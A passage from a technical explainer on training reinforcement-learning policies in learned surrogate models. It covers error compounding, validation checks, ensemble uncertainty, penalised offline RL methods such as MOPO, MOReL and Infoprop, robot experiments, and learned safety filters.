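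The network soon drove the simulated star into states unlike any in its training data. Entropy, for example, reached 62, while the highest value in the real data was 7.8. More data from ordinary runs didn't help, because they never enter such states. Thümmler and Kuroda therefore collected states from the network's own runs, computed the correct answer for each with the original solver, and retrained. Runs lasted 102 steps before retraining, and 150, 116, 286 and 163 steps after the four successive rounds. They lasted 557 steps when the researchers kept the best network so far instead of the latest and gave recent states more weight. The researchers also had to discard the records from just before each crash, because a network trained on them crashed at step 2.

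The same procedure did harm in a later phase, after the core had rebounded. Thümmler and Kuroda trained five networks with and without the added states. All five did worse with them, and mean survival fell from 64 steps to 6. They attribute this to the new data, which came from short runs that were already failing. Retraining fitted those states at the expense of normal ones. Before replacing a surrogate with a refitted one, a team should compare the two under the conditions in which the policy will work.

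### One-step and multi-step losses

The usual training loss is the squared error in the next state, starting from a true state. A multi-step loss instead runs the surrogate for k steps on its own predictions and compares every step with the record:

loss = (1/k) × [ |p(1) − s(1)|² + |p(2) − s(2)|² + … + |p(k) − s(k)|² ]

Here s(i) is the recorded state after i steps and p(i) is the predicted one. The surrogate computes p(i) from p(i−1) and the recorded action, starting from p(0) = s(0). Setting k = 1 gives the one-step loss.

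A small error that is always in the same direction hardly affects a one-step loss but dominates a multi-step one. In the reactor from the previous section, the real multiplier without control is 1.05 and the surrogate's is 0.99. Starting from x = 1, the squared error is 0.0036 after one step and 0.52 after ten, about 146 times as large.

Erik Talvitie proposed a related method that trains the surrogate on its own outputs. It runs the surrogate for a few steps, takes a predicted state as the new input, and uses the recorded next state as the correct answer. The surrogate then learns to return towards the recorded trajectory after an error. But the real system might not go from the predicted state to the recorded next state. In the reactor example, the recorded states are 1, 1.05 and 1.1025. The surrogate's first prediction is 0.99, so the training pair is 0.99 and 1.1025, which implies a multiplier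 of 1.114. The real reactor would go from 0.99 to 1.04. In this example the distortion disappears once the surrogate is accurate, but it can persist if the system is noisy or the surrogate is too simple to be exact. Data aggregation with a simulator avoids the problem, because the simulator can compute the correct next state from any input.

Long training rollouts also teach the surrogate little early in training, when it is so inaccurate that most of a long rollout is accumulated error. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) varied the rollout length in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model*. They trained a surrogate of a four-legged robot, based on a design from ETH Zurich, with five output networks that each predict the next state. The training rollout stops when their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. As the surrogate improves,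 the rollouts get longer, up to 32 steps.

The table compares this method with two fixed lengths. The errors are on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1.

| Length of training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The adaptive method also needed 72 per cent fewer rollout steps to match the accuracy of 32-step training. In one test sequence that Zymla and colleagues rendered as pictures, the robot predicted by the adaptively trained surrogate kept a realistic posture for all 160 steps, while the prediction of the surrogate trained on 8 steps had collapsed by step 96. The average errors differ much less than this one sequence suggests. The surrogate trained on 8 steps was the best of the three over 32 steps but the worst over 160. Since the policy trains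 on imagined rollouts of 160 steps, choosing a surrogate by its accuracy over 32 would have led to the wrong choice.

The disagreement among the five networks mattered only for choosing the lengths. When Zymla and colleagues replayed the same schedule of lengths without measuring disagreement, they got the same accuracy. A team that found a good hand-made schedule, with lengths that start short and grow, could probably do about as well.

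Zymla and colleagues trained policies in the adaptive surrogate and in a fixed-length one, and saw no clear difference between the policies even though the adaptive surrogate made better predictions. The fixed-length surrogate's remaining errors may not have changed which action looked best.

Ghasemloo and colleagues' call-centre surrogate shows the same mismatch in the opposite direction. Its typical error on waiting times was about 1, which is large when the reward penalises waits above 2 and above 4. Training the policy in the surrogate still saved time, because the policy finished its training in the simulator, where further training could correct the effects of the surrogate's errors.

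### One-step and open-loop checks

A one-step check compares predicted and actual next states on data not used to train the surrogate. Successive states in a log are nearly identical, so almost every randomly chosen test record has a close neighbour in the training data. Thümmler and Kuroda instead held back whole stretches of the run, but these came from the same simulated collapse as the training data. On these stretches, their network reached an R² of 0.87 to 0.94 for changes in radiation, energy and momentum, but on a separate simulation at higher resolution, R² for the energy change was only 0.06 to 0.32. A fair test needs entire trajectories that were not used in training, preferably from different conditions.

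The size of the error also has to be judged against a baseline. The star's energy usually changes so little in one step that the recorded change was exactly zero 59 per cent of the time, and the network's error was about 5,500 times the typical true change. The rest of the simulator amplified this error until the density fell by a factor of 100, and the run ended at step 2. Comparing the network with a rule that always predicts "no change" would reveal such a problem. Thümmler and Kuroda fixed it by having the network predict entropy and composition, which it could learn, and calculating the energy from those with the simulator's own equations. The simulation then ran for 102 steps.

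An open-loop check starts the surrogate at the first state of a recorded trajectory, replays the recorded actions, and plots the error against the number of steps. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) studied what determines the shape of this curve by training neural networks on artificial systems with three state variables. In these systems one number, like the reactor's multiplier, controls how quickly disturbances die out. When that number was well below 1, the error rose for a few steps and then levelled off. As it approached 1, the predictions got much worse, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot.

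Lambert and colleagues concluded that long-term error depends more on the system itself than on the choice of network or training method. Noise also had a disproportionate effect, since raising it from 10 to 15 times its normal level made the predictions about 15 times less accurate. In another test, setting all the actions to zero reduced the error about a hundredfold. The effect of an action in these systems varied randomly from one trajectory to the next, so no network could have learned it. An engineer who sees a steep error curve should therefore check whether the sensors record enough to make the system predictable before trying a larger network.

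The curve depends so much on the system that it is useful only for comparing surrogates of the same system. It can also make a surrogate look worse than it is, because it leaves out the corrections that feedback would make, or better than it is, because it covers only the old policy's actions.

### Fourteen networks in the closed loop

These checks are not enough, because a surrogate with lower test error can fail sooner in the closed loop. Thümmler and Kuroda tested this with fourteen networks from two families. The narrow networks were trained on the few densest cells of the star, and the broad ones on cells across its whole radius. On a common test set, the narrow networks had an error of 0.150 in one key variable and the broad ones 0.023. Across five training runs of each kind, the narrow networks lasted a median of 75 steps in the closed loop and the broad ones only 21.

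Over all fourteen, larger errors went with longer survival, with a rank correlation of +0.73 (+1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one reversed the other). This only reflects the difference between the two families. Once Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for family, the correlation was −0.04. The growth of error over several steps predicted survival no better.

The errors of two versions of one network differed by about 3 per cent, but one version lasted 56 steps and the other 397. In another pair, the errors differed by less than 1 per cent, and the networks lasted 326 and 389 steps. The network with the lower error lasted longer in both pairs, but the errors did not show how much longer it would last. Thümmler and Kuroda themselves call the two pairs an anecdote.

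Fourteen networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship within each family, and they all come from one simulation of one star. Survival is also unusually sensitive to small errors, which would probably matter far less in a well-damped building. Accuracy did matter when the error was very large, as it was for the energy. These results suggest that offline error is useful for rejecting bad surrogates but not for choosing among the rest.

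Chance is a source of error in closed-loop runs. One network lasted 2,625 steps, but when Thümmler and Kuroda repeated its training five times with different random starting weights, the new networks lasted between 666 and 1,862. They also ran one network in two software versions whose outputs agreed to about fifteen decimal places. In one version it passed 2,000 steps, and in the other it stopped at step 293 every time. Earlier, they had concluded from single runs that a wider network did harm, but five repeats showed no such effect. Comparing two surrogates therefore requires training each one several times.

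A simulation that runs to the end without crashing can also still be wrong. In one test, the exact solver handled the 99.88 per cent of cells in which the network's input looked unfamiliar. The run never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the density at the centre was 19.9 per cent too low. In another test, several runs reached the end with central densities eight to nine orders of magnitude too low.

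The density error grew linearly, which Thümmler and Kuroda attribute to errors that tend to have the same sign. If errors add up, a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors partly cancel and grow with the square root of that number. In some of their tests, the bias was about a quarter of the average error. Over 6,000 steps, a bias of that size would contribute roughly 20 times as much to the total as random errors. Averaging absolute errors doesn't show this bias, so a one-step check should also report the average signed error.

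Multi-step training had mixed success against this drift. Before the core rebounded, training over eight steps made no measurable difference. After the rebound, a variant stopped the error from growing over eight-step rollouts and raised survival from 31 steps to 65, but the failure then moved to a region the training had not covered. Another method was more reliable. It penalised the network during training for strong responses to small changes in the inputs that came from its own earlier outputs, and it lengthened survival by about 36 per cent without reducing accuracy.

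Replacing the calculation with a network did not make the simulation faster. The calculation took only 16.9 per cent of the time on the processor that determined the overall speed, so even a network that ran instantly could have sped up the simulation by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.169), or 1.2. A network that used 5.8 times less compute per call only matched the original speed. Handing unfamiliar cells back to the solver made the simulation 4 to 6 per cent slower, because nearly all the cells were unfamiliar. Thümmler and Kuroda recommend measuring a calculation's share of the running time before building a surrogate for it.

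### Actions that the data do not contain

A surrogate can pass all these tests and still be wrong about the effect of a new action. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) give an example from epidemics in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*. Their agent-based simulator, which computes each individual's behaviour separately, places people on a grid, and infection passes between neighbours. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. A lockdown sets the chance of infection to zero for several steps. The surrogate predicts only how many people are in each state.

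One version of the surrogate was trained on runs with a constant infection rate, and a second was also trained on runs with lockdowns. On test runs without lockdowns, the first version was slightly more accurate. With the most accurate type of surrogate, its error was 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the second version. On test runs with lockdowns, its error was 18.5, compared with 3.4. In one case the first version predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. A policy trained in it would learn to avoid lockdowns, yet it would have scored better than the second version if the test had included only runs without lockdowns.

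The failure occurs because the infection rate never changed in the middle of a run in the training data. The data therefore don't show how infections respond to a sudden change, and surrogates that fit the data equally well can make opposite predictions about a lockdown. More runs of the same kind wouldn't help. Building knowledge of the system into the surrogate helps somewhat. When trained without lockdown data, a surrogate that combined standard epidemic equations with a neural network had an error of 18.5, compared with 49.4 for a purely learned one.

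Dyer and colleagues set the conditions of every run themselves. Records of a real system can also mislead because the actions may have depended on something that wasn't recorded. Suppose a thermostat heats harder on windy days and the log doesn't include the wind. Heavy heating then coincides with falling temperatures, and a surrogate may learn that heating cools the room. Its predictions remain accurate while the old thermostat controls the heating, but fail under a new policy that changes how heating varies with the wind. The remedy is to vary some actions at random, within safe limits, and to keep some of those trials for testing.

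### Repairing the surrogate where the optimiser looks

Training will lead the policy to any remaining places where the surrogate is too optimistic. A team that can make only a few more measurements has to choose where to make them. Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026), in *Online Surrogate Repair*, studied this choice for the design of materials and similar products, where each measurement may need a laboratory. They compared rules for choosing 32 extra measurements on 40 artificial design problems. They measured the surrogate's average error and its *regret*, which is how far the design it ranks first falls short of the best one, as a share of the range of possible results.

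Measuring where the surrogate was most uncertain reduced regret by only 0.06 on average, about the same as measuring at random. A rule called *expected improvement* reduced it by 0.41. The rule scores each design by

expected improvement = E[ max(y − b, 0) ],

where y is the design's uncertain true value and b is the best value measured so far. Suppose b is 10. A design that is certain to reach 9.9 scores 0. A design with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 14, and otherwise below 10, scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it gets the measurement. If it really is that good, the search has found a better design. If not, the team has removed a false peak that would have attracted the search. The surrogate's average error hardly changed under any rule, and it fell slightly more under the two rules that did little for regret.

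Feng and colleagues then let a language model propose designs for 200 rounds and used the surrogate to score them. Without repair, the final regret was 0.143. Taking 32 measurements before the search began lowered it to 0.098, and spreading the same number over the search lowered it to 0.055. Late measurements are more useful because by then it is clear which of the surrogate's errors the search is exploiting.

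Measuring only the latest proposal is not enough. On a benchmark for discovering new materials, Feng and colleagues allowed ten measurements in 100 rounds and scored the best material found. Measuring the latest proposal at regular intervals scored 78.4, about the same as never updating the surrogate (78.7). Using expected improvement to choose which of all past proposals to measure scored 128.3. The "measurements" came from a second, more accurate learned model, so the result still needs to be tested with real experiments.

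Feng and colleagues have not tested the method with reinforcement learning, where each measurement would be a whole rollout and take far more computation. The closest equivalent would be to save candidate policies throughout training, periodically use the simulator to run the one with the highest expected improvement, and add the resulting transitions to the surrogate's training data. These transitions would supplement the exploratory data rather than replace it, because they would correct errors only in regions the search already leads to.

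### A checklist

These tests are in rough order of cost. Scoring the finished policy is a separate task.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Time the part that the surrogate will replace | Even an instant surrogate would barely shorten training |
| One-step error on whole trajectories from new conditions, with and without its sign | The surrogate does no better than predicting "no change", or its errors mostly point the same way |
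| Open-loop error at every step, up to the length of the policy's training rollouts | The error reaches that of always predicting the mean before the rollout ends |
| Predictions for deliberately changed actions | The predicted effect has the wrong size or sign |
| Closed-loop runs in the surrogate and the simulator, with several policies and at least five training runs of each surrogate | States leave the recorded range, a key quantity drifts, or the surrogate ranks the policies in the wrong order |
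| Simulator runs of the policies that score highest in the surrogate | Predicted returns are consistently too high |
| All of the above after each refit | The new surrogate does worse than the old one |

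## Training the policy with uncertainty estimates

Training takes the policy beyond the logged data, where nobody has measured the surrogate's error. Engineers therefore train several surrogates on the same log and measure how much their predictions differ. A large difference suggests that the log contains too little data to predict what happens next, so the training procedure can rely less on that part of the rollout.

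### How an ensemble separates two kinds of uncertainty

The standard design is a *probabilistic ensemble*, a handful of neural networks that each take a state and an action and predict a bell curve for the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Training has three steps:

1. Make a separate data set for each network by drawing records from the log at random, with replacement, until the set is as large as the log. Each set then holds about 63 per cent of the distinct records, some of them several times.
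2. Give each network different random starting weights.
3. Adjust each network to minimise the average over its data set of

loss = (s − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²,

where s is the recorded next state. The first term is large when the mean is wrong and the variance small. The second keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. For a group of records that the network can't tell apart, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. If somebody opens a window at unpredictable times, σ² therefore grows to cover the resulting scatter.

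The ensemble gives separate measures of the system's own randomness and of the uncertainty from missing data. With m as the average of the networks' means,

aleatoric variance = average of σ² over the networks

epistemic variance = average of (μ − m)² over the networks.

Suppose five networks predict a room's temperature. On an ordinary day their means are 19.9, 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 and 20.1 °C, and each gives a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The aleatoric variance is 0.09 and the epistemic variance is 0.004. On a −15 °C day, which the log doesn't contain, the means are 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21 °C. The aleatoric variance is still 0.09, but the epistemic variance rises to 2, a standard deviation of about 1.4 °C.

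The networks differ on the cold day because no data constrain them there, so each extrapolates from its own starting weights and its own sample of the log. In a test from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), disagreement and true error were both low near the training data and high away from it. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues reproduce this test in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026). Disagreement isn't guaranteed to match error, since networks trained on one log can also agree on the same wrong answer. The next section covers this problem.

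### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, trains an ensemble but does not use the disagreement among its models. It limits error by keeping imagined rollouts short. Like Abbeel and Ng's procedure, it alternates between collecting real data and refitting the surrogate. After each refit, it picks many recorded states, runs the policy in the surrogate for k steps from each, and uses the imagined steps to improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

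With a per-step probability error of 0.01, the simple bound on the return gap is 49.5 points for a 100-step rollout and 0.1 for a five-step one. Short rollouts can still cover a long task because they start at points throughout it. In the heat-pump problem, five-step rollouts could start at every recorded quarter-hour of the fortnight.

MBPO uses a *value function*, a learned estimate of all future rewards from a given state, to account for rewards after the last step. If the policy heats the walls at noon to save electricity in the evening, the rollout ends before the saving, so only the value function includes it. The choice of k is crude because the same number applies to familiar and unfamiliar states.

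Later methods set the length of each rollout by how much the networks disagree. MACURA, the algorithm in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, stops any rollout that leaves a "certain area" of states and actions in which the networks differ by less than a threshold. It also caps rollouts at about ten steps, because small errors inside the area can still add up.

### A penalty on the reward

MBPO can correct its surrogate because it keeps collecting data. In *offline* reinforcement learning the log is fixed, and a policy that exploits an error will go on exploiting it until somebody deploys the policy. Tianhe Yu and colleagues designed MOPO (2020) for this case. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

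penalised reward = r − w·u,

where u is the surrogate's estimated uncertainty about that step and w is the penalty weight.

The weight w can change which of two options is preferred when they are compared by their whole return. Option A has a predicted return of 10 and a spread of 0.5, while option B has a predicted return of 14 and a spread of 3. Their penalised returns are 10 − 0.5w and 14 − 3w, which are equal when 2.5w = 4, or w = 1.6. Below that weight, B has the higher penalised return (11 against 9.5 at w = 1), and above it, A does (9 against 8 at w = 2).

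The weight at which the choice flips, 1.6, depends on how uncertainty is measured. If u were the variance instead of the spread, its values for the two options would be 0.25 and 9, and the choice would flip at a weight of about 0.46. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or multiplying all rewards by ten would also change this weight. A weight that worked in another paper therefore means little without that paper's exact definition of u and its reward scale.

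The penalty has a good theoretical justification. If the penalty at every imagined step is at least as large as the extra return that the surrogate's error at that step could add, then a policy's penalised return in the surrogate is never higher than its real return. Training picks the policy with the highest penalised return, so if the policy that collected the log has a penalised return of 9, the chosen policy will have a real return of at least 9, provided training finds the maximum.

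In practice nobody knows how much return an error could add. The safe value of w would often be very large, since one wrong step can change all the rewards after it. The disagreement is also only a proxy for the error. Engineers therefore tune w, and the guarantee doesn't carry over to the tuned value.

A newer approach, *adversarial model learning*, makes the surrogate itself pessimistic. It trains the policy to raise its return and the surrogate to lower that return, within the limits that the data allow. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that RAMBO, a well-known version, can severely underestimate the value of actions and that its training updates can grow without limit. They designed their own method to address those failures. This approach therefore also has to control how much pessimism it applies.

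### Stopping where the networks disagree

MOReL, published by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues in 2020, uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. For each state and action, it measures the largest distance between any two networks' predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state that it can't leave and that earns a low reward at every step.

With a threshold of 1 on the spread, option B is excluded whether its predicted return is 14 or 1,400. With a threshold of 4, B is chosen because its predicted return of 14 beats the alternative's 10, and its uncertainty isn't penalized. A threshold is easier to reason about than a penalty weight, but it treats a spread just below the threshold as if it were zero.

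MACURA also stops rollouts at a threshold, but without the low reward. When a rollout simply stops, the value function still estimates what would have followed. That estimate can be too high, so the policy may keep heading toward the threshold. If the policy also acts in the real system, it will soon get there, and the new data will correct the estimate. Offline, the log is fixed and nothing corrects the estimate, so the rollout also needs a penalty at the threshold.

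### Tracking the information lost along a rollout

MBPO and MACURA both roll out an ensemble by *trajectory sampling*. At each step, the program picks one network at random and draws the next state from that network's bell curve. This treats the networks' disagreement as if it were randomness in the system. If aleatoric and epistemic variance are each 0.09 per step in a quantity that drifts, the rollout's variance after 20 steps is 3.6, twice the true 1.8.

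*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that removes the extra variance and records how much information the rollout has lost because of it. Infoprop treats the surrogate as a noisy channel in which the real next state is the signal and the networks' disagreement is the noise. For a single variable, let a be the aleatoric variance, d the epistemic variance and m the networks' combined mean. (If the networks' variances differ, m gives more weight to networks with smaller variances, and a is the harmonic mean of the variances.) Each step then works as follows.

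1. Draw a provisional next state, z, by trajectory sampling.
2. Calculate K = a/(a + d), the share of the variation in z that comes from the system itself.
3. Draw the next state from a bell curve with mean m + K(z − m) and variance v = ad/(a + d).
4. Add the entropy of that bell curve to a running total.

Over many draws, the next state has variance a, as it should. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, here the uncertainty that remains about the real next state once the surrogate has produced z. If the networks agree perfectly, d and v are zero and no information is lost.

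For the room on the ordinary day, K is 0.96 and v is 0.0038. With temperatures rounded to hundredths of a degree, the step loses about 4.7 bits. On the cold day K is 0.04, so the sampled network has almost no effect, the result stays near the mean, and the loss is about 6.9 bits. The loss can't rise much further, because v never exceeds a. A spread of 14 °C would give about the same loss as one of 1.4 °C, so the method can detect unfamiliar states by comparing them with familiar ones, but it is a poor measure of the size of the error.

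Infoprop sets two thresholds on information loss for each state variable and stops a rollout when any threshold is crossed. It recalculates the thresholds from the real data each time the surrogate is retrained. The first caps the loss in a single step at the 99th percentile of the one-step losses on that data. The second caps the rollout's total loss at 100 times the 1st percentile of those losses. If the 1st percentile is 4 bits, the total is capped at 400 bits, and a rollout that loses 4.7 bits a step can run for 85 steps.

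In a test on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO's schedule allowed 11 steps and MACURA's cap was 10, while Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100. They also stayed closer to the real distribution of states. The full training method, Infoprop-Dyna, did as well as MACURA or better on several standard simulated robots and clearly better than MBPO. ("Dyna" is the older name for training a policy on a mixture of real and imagined experience.)

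However, learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the cause is the value function, which can overfit when it trains on a lot of consistent data. The derivation also assumes that the networks' errors average out to zero inside the low-uncertainty area. If all the networks' predictions are too high by the same amount, neither the combined mean nor the recorded loss will reflect the error.

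### A walking robot trained from a fixed log

The most detailed evidence on penalty weights comes from ETH Zurich. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies to make the four-legged robot ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1 walk at a commanded speed and direction. The surrogate is called RWM-O in the first version of the paper and RWM-U in a later one.

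The surrogate takes the last 32 observations and actions (0.64 seconds) as input to one shared network. Five output networks each predict a mean and a variance for the next observation. Li and colleagues trained the surrogate with a loss over eight prediction steps. The rollout continues from the average of the five means, and the uncertainty u is the variance among them. On test trajectories, u rose with the prediction error as the rollout moved away from the last real observation, while the aleatoric estimate stayed low.

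Li and colleagues trained the policy by combining MOPO's penalty with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They report that MOPO used one-step rollouts, while theirs lasted 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. With 4,096 rollouts at a time and up to 2,500 rounds, a policy could take about a billion steps in the learned model, equal to about 237 days of walking.

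Li and colleagues varied the penalty weight and tested the trained policies on the true dynamics. With weights up to 0.5, imagined rewards were high, but the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With weights of 2.0 and above, it stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0, the imagined reward rose steadily, the uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked well. Trials on both physical robots showed the same pattern with weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0.

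An engineer who chose a policy by imagined reward alone would have picked one of those that failed. The useful range of weights can also be narrow. A weight of 1.0 worked, but 0.5 was too low and 2.0 made the policy too cautious.

In a simulation comparison that isolates the effect of the penalty fairly well, Li and colleagues trained policies with the same type of surrogate and the same PPO algorithm, but without the penalty. These policies did acceptably on a robot arm that only had to reach for a point, provided the data covered the task well, but they led to collisions and falls on the walking robots. The method with the penalty did best on both walking tasks, and a mixture of data from all stages of an earlier policy's training gave the best results.

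For the hardware test, Li and colleagues mixed simulated data with records from the real ANYmal D. The table gives normalised scores on the real robot.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Penalised, 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| Penalised, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Penalised, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Penalised, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
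| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| PPO trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The policy trained on the best mixture clearly beat the policy that collected the data, which is the main promise of offline training. It beat the simulator-trained policy by only 0.03, about the size of the reported variation, so it is safer to call it "as good as" that policy than "better". The method still relied on the simulator for 80 per cent of the data in the best mixture.

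More surprisingly, adding further real data made the policy worse. Li and colleagues explain that the real records contain few risky movements and almost no falls, so a surrogate trained mostly on them can't learn what a fall looks like. Cestero and colleagues similarly found that expert data cover too narrow a range. But the appendix to Li and colleagues' paper puts the real data at about 200,000 steps in total, roughly an hour of walking, and doesn't explain where the 400,000 and 600,000 steps in the mixtures came from. If the mixtures repeated the same hour of data, part of the decline may reflect the loss of varied simulated data rather than any harm from the real records.

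### Racing after eleven minutes of driving

Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026), at RWTH Aachen University, tested the other route, in which the policy keeps collecting real data. In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, they used Infoprop-Dyna to train the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, to race around a track. The robot falls over without constant control and can turn only indirectly, through gyroscopic effects and its wheel's contact with the ground. Small differences in motor torque quickly lead to quite different movements.

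The policy observed the robot's motion and the next 30 points of the track, and it set the motor torques directly. The reward favoured speed along the track and penalised crashing and leaving the centre line. The surrogate predicted only the robot's motion, and the program calculated the robot's position on the track from the known map. It is sensible to calculate any part of the system that obeys exact rules, because the surrogate can't make errors in a part it doesn't predict.

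Training started with one minute of data from a person steering the robot by joystick through an existing controller. The policy learned to take corners within five minutes of real driving and completed its first lap after six. Its performance peaked after 11 minutes, with an average speed of 0.5 metres per second and a top speed of 0.97, compared with 0.15 and 0.33 for the joystick-driven controller. The policy had learned to let the wheel slip in fast corners, an effect that is hard to reproduce in a simulator built from equations.

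Subhasish and colleagues describe a single training run on one fixed track, so the result shows that such fast learning is possible, but not how reliably it happens. The baseline controller is also weak because it wasn't designed for racing. The 11 minutes include only the driving, not the training, which ran on a computing cluster. The researchers did not run the robot with the uncertainty estimates switched off, so the experiment can't show how much of the success came from Infoprop.

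### Learned safety filters

A policy that learns on a real machine has to try actions that might break it. A *safety filter* between the policy and the machine lets harmless actions through and changes the others as little as possible. Classical filters need either detailed equations of the system or a lot of computation. The Aachen group has built two filters from probabilistic ensembles instead.

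Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train a second policy to act as the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs some initial data and a definition of failure, such as a robot falling over. At each step, the filter draws a boundary through the possible actions and allows only those on one side. If the first policy chooses an action on the other side, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed one.

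For a cart that takes a push between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), the filter outputs a single number u between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the safe direction and its size gives the strictness. The push a must satisfy

a ≥ 2u − 1 if u is positive, and a ≤ 2u + 1 if u is negative.

With u = 0.5, the cart may only push to the right. With u = −0.75, the push must be −0.5 or less, so if the policy proposes 0.2, the cart pushes left at half strength. Values of u near zero allow almost any push.

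The filter trains entirely in the surrogate. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and inside the certain area. If a step fails either condition, the filter receives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), equal to the maximum possible return, and the rollout ends. Much as in MOReL, leaving the certain area counts as a failure even if the step is safe. A small penalty on the size of u discourages needless restrictions. Once the filter passes a test in the surrogate, the policy trains with the filter in place and collects real data. With that data, the next surrogate has a larger certain area, so the next filter can be less strict.

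Eisele and colleagues made two choices about training data that other teams could copy. They started many rollouts from states in which earlier rollouts had failed, and others from states that earned high returns, where an overcautious filter would do the most harm. They also trained the filter on both the current policy's actions with added noise and random actions, so that it would not depend on the policy behaving sensibly.

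Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to a goal near its limits, and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables. Over ten training runs on each, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of three alternatives: PPO-Lagrangian, which keeps the average number of failures within a budget; DH-RL, an earlier learned filter that trains by interacting with a simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna without a filter. On the cart, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run.

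All the safe methods earned lower returns than Infoprop-Dyna on both tasks. Among the safe methods, Dyna-SAuR had the best return on the cart and about equalled PPO-Lagrangian on Walker, where Dyna-SAuR stopped improving because the certain area grew slowly. The failure counts start only after each method has received its initial data, and collecting such data on a real machine may be the most dangerous part. Eisele and colleagues tested only in simulation, and the filter's safety depends on how accurate the surrogate is within the certain area.

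*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) describes the group's other filter, UPSi, which plans during operation. UPSi calculates the range of states that could follow a proposed action, and requires that whole range to satisfy the safety limits and remain where the ensemble is accurate. If no safe continuation exists, UPSi changes the action. The paper reports much safer exploration than with earlier filters based on neural networks, and performance comparable to MBPO's. UPSi has to solve a planning problem at every step, whereas Dyna-SAuR does most of its computation before deployment. However, because UPSi checks the actual situation, it doesn't rely on a filter policy having generalised to it.

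Both filters work on measured quantities such as positions and speeds. Robots that work from camera images need a surrogate with latent states, and a filter built on one can classify an unfamiliar danger as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, of Carnegie Mellon University, use the surrogate's epistemic uncertainty to steer the robot away from such situations too. But according to the 2026 overview by Frauenknecht and colleagues, few researchers have studied uncertainty in latent surrogates, which behave differently from surrogates of measured quantities.

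### Choosing the penalty weight when real trials are scarce

A team with a fixed log may be able to run only three or four trials on the real system, so it should first use the log and the surrogate to narrow the range of weights.

The team can estimate a starting weight from the log. It cuts held-out trajectories into segments as long as the imagined rollouts, replays each segment's actions in the surrogate, and records how far the predicted return exceeds the real one. It also adds up the uncertainty u along each segment. A reasonable first weight makes the penalty at least as large as the excess in 95 per cent of the segments. If the total u is about 0.5 in each segment and 95 per cent of the excesses are below 1.0, the weight is 2, and the policy in the earlier example would choose option A. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because it is based on logged actions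 and not on the ones the policy will learn to choose during training.

The next step is to train policies at several weights around that value, which takes only computing time. Neighboring weights should differ by no more than about a factor of two, because the useful weights in the ETH results lay somewhere between 0.5 and 2.0, and a search in steps of a factor of ten could have missed them. For each policy, the team should plot the imagined return and the average u along its rollouts, and watch some of the rollouts. If u is far above its level on the logged data, the policy is probably exploiting errors. If the imagined robot hardly moves, the weight is too high, which the team can see without a real trial. Even a rough simulator can eliminate more candidates.

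The real trials should then start with the highest weight whose policy does something useful, and move down one step at a time. The team stops when performance no longer improves or the machine comes close to a limit. Starting in the middle of the range would take fewer trials on average, but it risks a policy that fails badly, and a fall can set the team back more than several extra trials. Each trial adds records from states the policy visits, so the team should refit the surrogate and check the starting value again before lowering the weight further.

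This order works only if a policy that does little is safe. That was true of ANYmal D, which stood still. In the unstable reactor described earlier, the temperature drifts away if the policy does too little, so the team can't treat a high weight as the cautious choice. The team needs a backup controller known to stabilise the system, which should take over whenever the temperature leaves a set range.

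If the policy can keep collecting data, Infoprop's thresholds remove the need for the weight. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same percentiles and factor of 100 in all their main experiments, without tuning them. But these settings only determine which imagined steps the policy can learn from, and do not make its first real trials safe.

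## Errors that uncertainty estimates miss

Penalties, stopping rules and learned safety filters all rest on the assumption that a surrogate is reliable where separately trained networks agree. That assumption is reasonable when missing data are the only source of error, but it fails when something leads all the networks to the same wrong answer, because an error they share produces no disagreement.

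### When every network makes the same mistake

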